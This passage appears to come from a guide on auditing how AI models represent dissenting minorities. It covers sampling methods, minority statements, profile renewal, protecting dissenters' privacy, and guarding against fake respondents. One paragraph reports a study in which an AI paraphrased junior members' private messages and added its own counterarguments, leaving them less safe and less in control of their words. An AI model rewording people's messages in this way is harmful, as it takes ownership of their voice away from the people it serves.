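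The results are also less precise than they look. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations on 85 known networks of sex workers and drug users, in which the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of a simple random sample. At that rate, a sample of 500 reformers would be only as precise as a simple random sample of 50 to 100. Researchers often plan for a much smaller increase in variance. *Our health counts*, a survey of Inuit in Ottawa that began with eight seeds, chose its target of 500 adults by assuming that the variance would only double.

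Chain-referral sampling is therefore better for learning reformers' reasons than for counting them. If everyone recruited is a reformer, the sample can't show what share of the community reformers make up, so the builder still needs a random survey to estimate it. The sample will also miss reformers who have never met another reformer.

### Recording reasons and keeping them current

An open-ended question can collect the reasons that a distribution lacks, but many people will skip it. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), 261 of 576 people (45.3%) answered an optional question about what the survey had left out. At that rate, about 29 of the example community's 65 recorded dissenters would give a reason.

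The builder can then add a separate minority statement to the profile, giving the reformers' argument and their share of the community. Reformers should write this statement themselves or approve it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested an AI that paraphrased junior members' private messages, posted them to the group and added its own counterarguments. The juniors wrote more, but they felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. In interviews, they said they felt less ownership of the reworded messages. When the AI only posted its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt no less safe, so the rewording probably caused these problems.

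Minority statements make replies longer and can annoy the majority. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval of an answer. The auditor should therefore ask the reformers' opponents whether the reply describes their own position fairly. They can say yes even if they dislike seeing the reformers' position beside it.

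Every profile should also have a date and a scheduled renewal. GAMAAN's repeated surveys on Iran's political system are a useful model because they distinguish reformers from people who want a different system. In *Iranians Attitudes toward Political Systems* (2022), 8% wanted reforms within the Islamic Republic, 21% wanted structural changes and a transition away from it, and 18% wanted to preserve the revolution's principles. GAMAAN found no drastic change from the previous year.

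Renewing a profile every year may waste money. If the share of reformers in the example community grew from 10% by one percentage point a year, two surveys of 1,200 people each would have to differ by about 2.5 points to rule out chance. A change that large would take about three years. A builder could renew the profile every three years, or sooner after a major event such as a ruling by the community's leaders.

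### How an audit can fail

An auditor decides which disputes count, and she may notice only those that interest people like herself. She should publish her list of disputes and her criteria before questioning the model, and let any member propose an addition with evidence that the dispute exists. Members who want stricter rules need the same access as those who want looser ones. A panel of members shouldn't settle the list by majority vote, since that could exclude the minorities the auditor is looking for. Members often disagree about what is worth reporting. Zhao and colleagues report that most of the Hawaiian educators found a test example about picking pineapples offensive, but some saw no bias in it.

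Small samples also produce unstable figures. If the example community's survey recorded 43 reformers one year, an identical survey could by chance record anywhere from about 30 to 56 the next, even if opinion had not changed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that models trained on sparse data about a subgroup may fall back on stereotypes. The auditor should publish the number of people behind every share and its margin of error. She should also set a minimum number below which she describes a position without estimating its share. Combining three yearly surveys would reduce the margin on the reformers' share from 1.1 percentage points to 0.6, but it would make any recent change harder to see.

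The greatest danger is to the dissenters, who may lose their jobs, their families or their membership if others identify them. Removing names isn't enough. If an auditor publishes that a congregation has 12 dissenters and that 11 of them are men, its members know that one woman dissents and may guess who she is. A distinctive phrase in a quoted answer can also identify someone, and a chain-referral study creates a record of who knows whom. The auditor should publish figures only for large areas, withhold small counts along with any totals that would reveal them by subtraction, and quote people only with their consent. She should also delete recruitment links after calculating the weights.

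Zhao and colleagues recommend that a trusted community host its own reports, so that technology companies can't appropriate them. This is sensible protection against outsiders, but if the community's leaders control the server, it could give them a list of their critics. Some of the educators wanted state education officials to govern such a system, while others wanted no government involvement. For an audit of internal dissent, it is probably safer for an independent institution outside the leaders' control to keep the raw answers, and safer still not to collect names at all. GAMAAN, whose surveys are anonymous, has also completed a formal data protection assessment.

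Finally, a vocal faction or a government can pose as a reform movement by flooding an open survey or consultation. GAMAAN's Ammar Maleki told Research Live (2022) that his team monitors its samples in real time, tests respondents' honesty and uses technical measures against bots and repeated answers from one device. These checks can catch fake respondents but not a small group of very active real people. To guard against such a group, profile builders can take reasons from any source but estimate the share of people who hold each view only from a random sample. If 200 members of the example community sent in 3,000 comments, a random survey of 1,200 people would probably include none of those members, which would put their share of the community below about 0.3%.

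Genuine reformers who are afraid to speak could also be missing from that survey, so the auditor shouldn't dismiss a movement because of one low figure. She could repeat the question with stronger anonymity and see whether support rises. If it stays near zero, the profile can still include the faction's argument alongside the share of respondents who support it.
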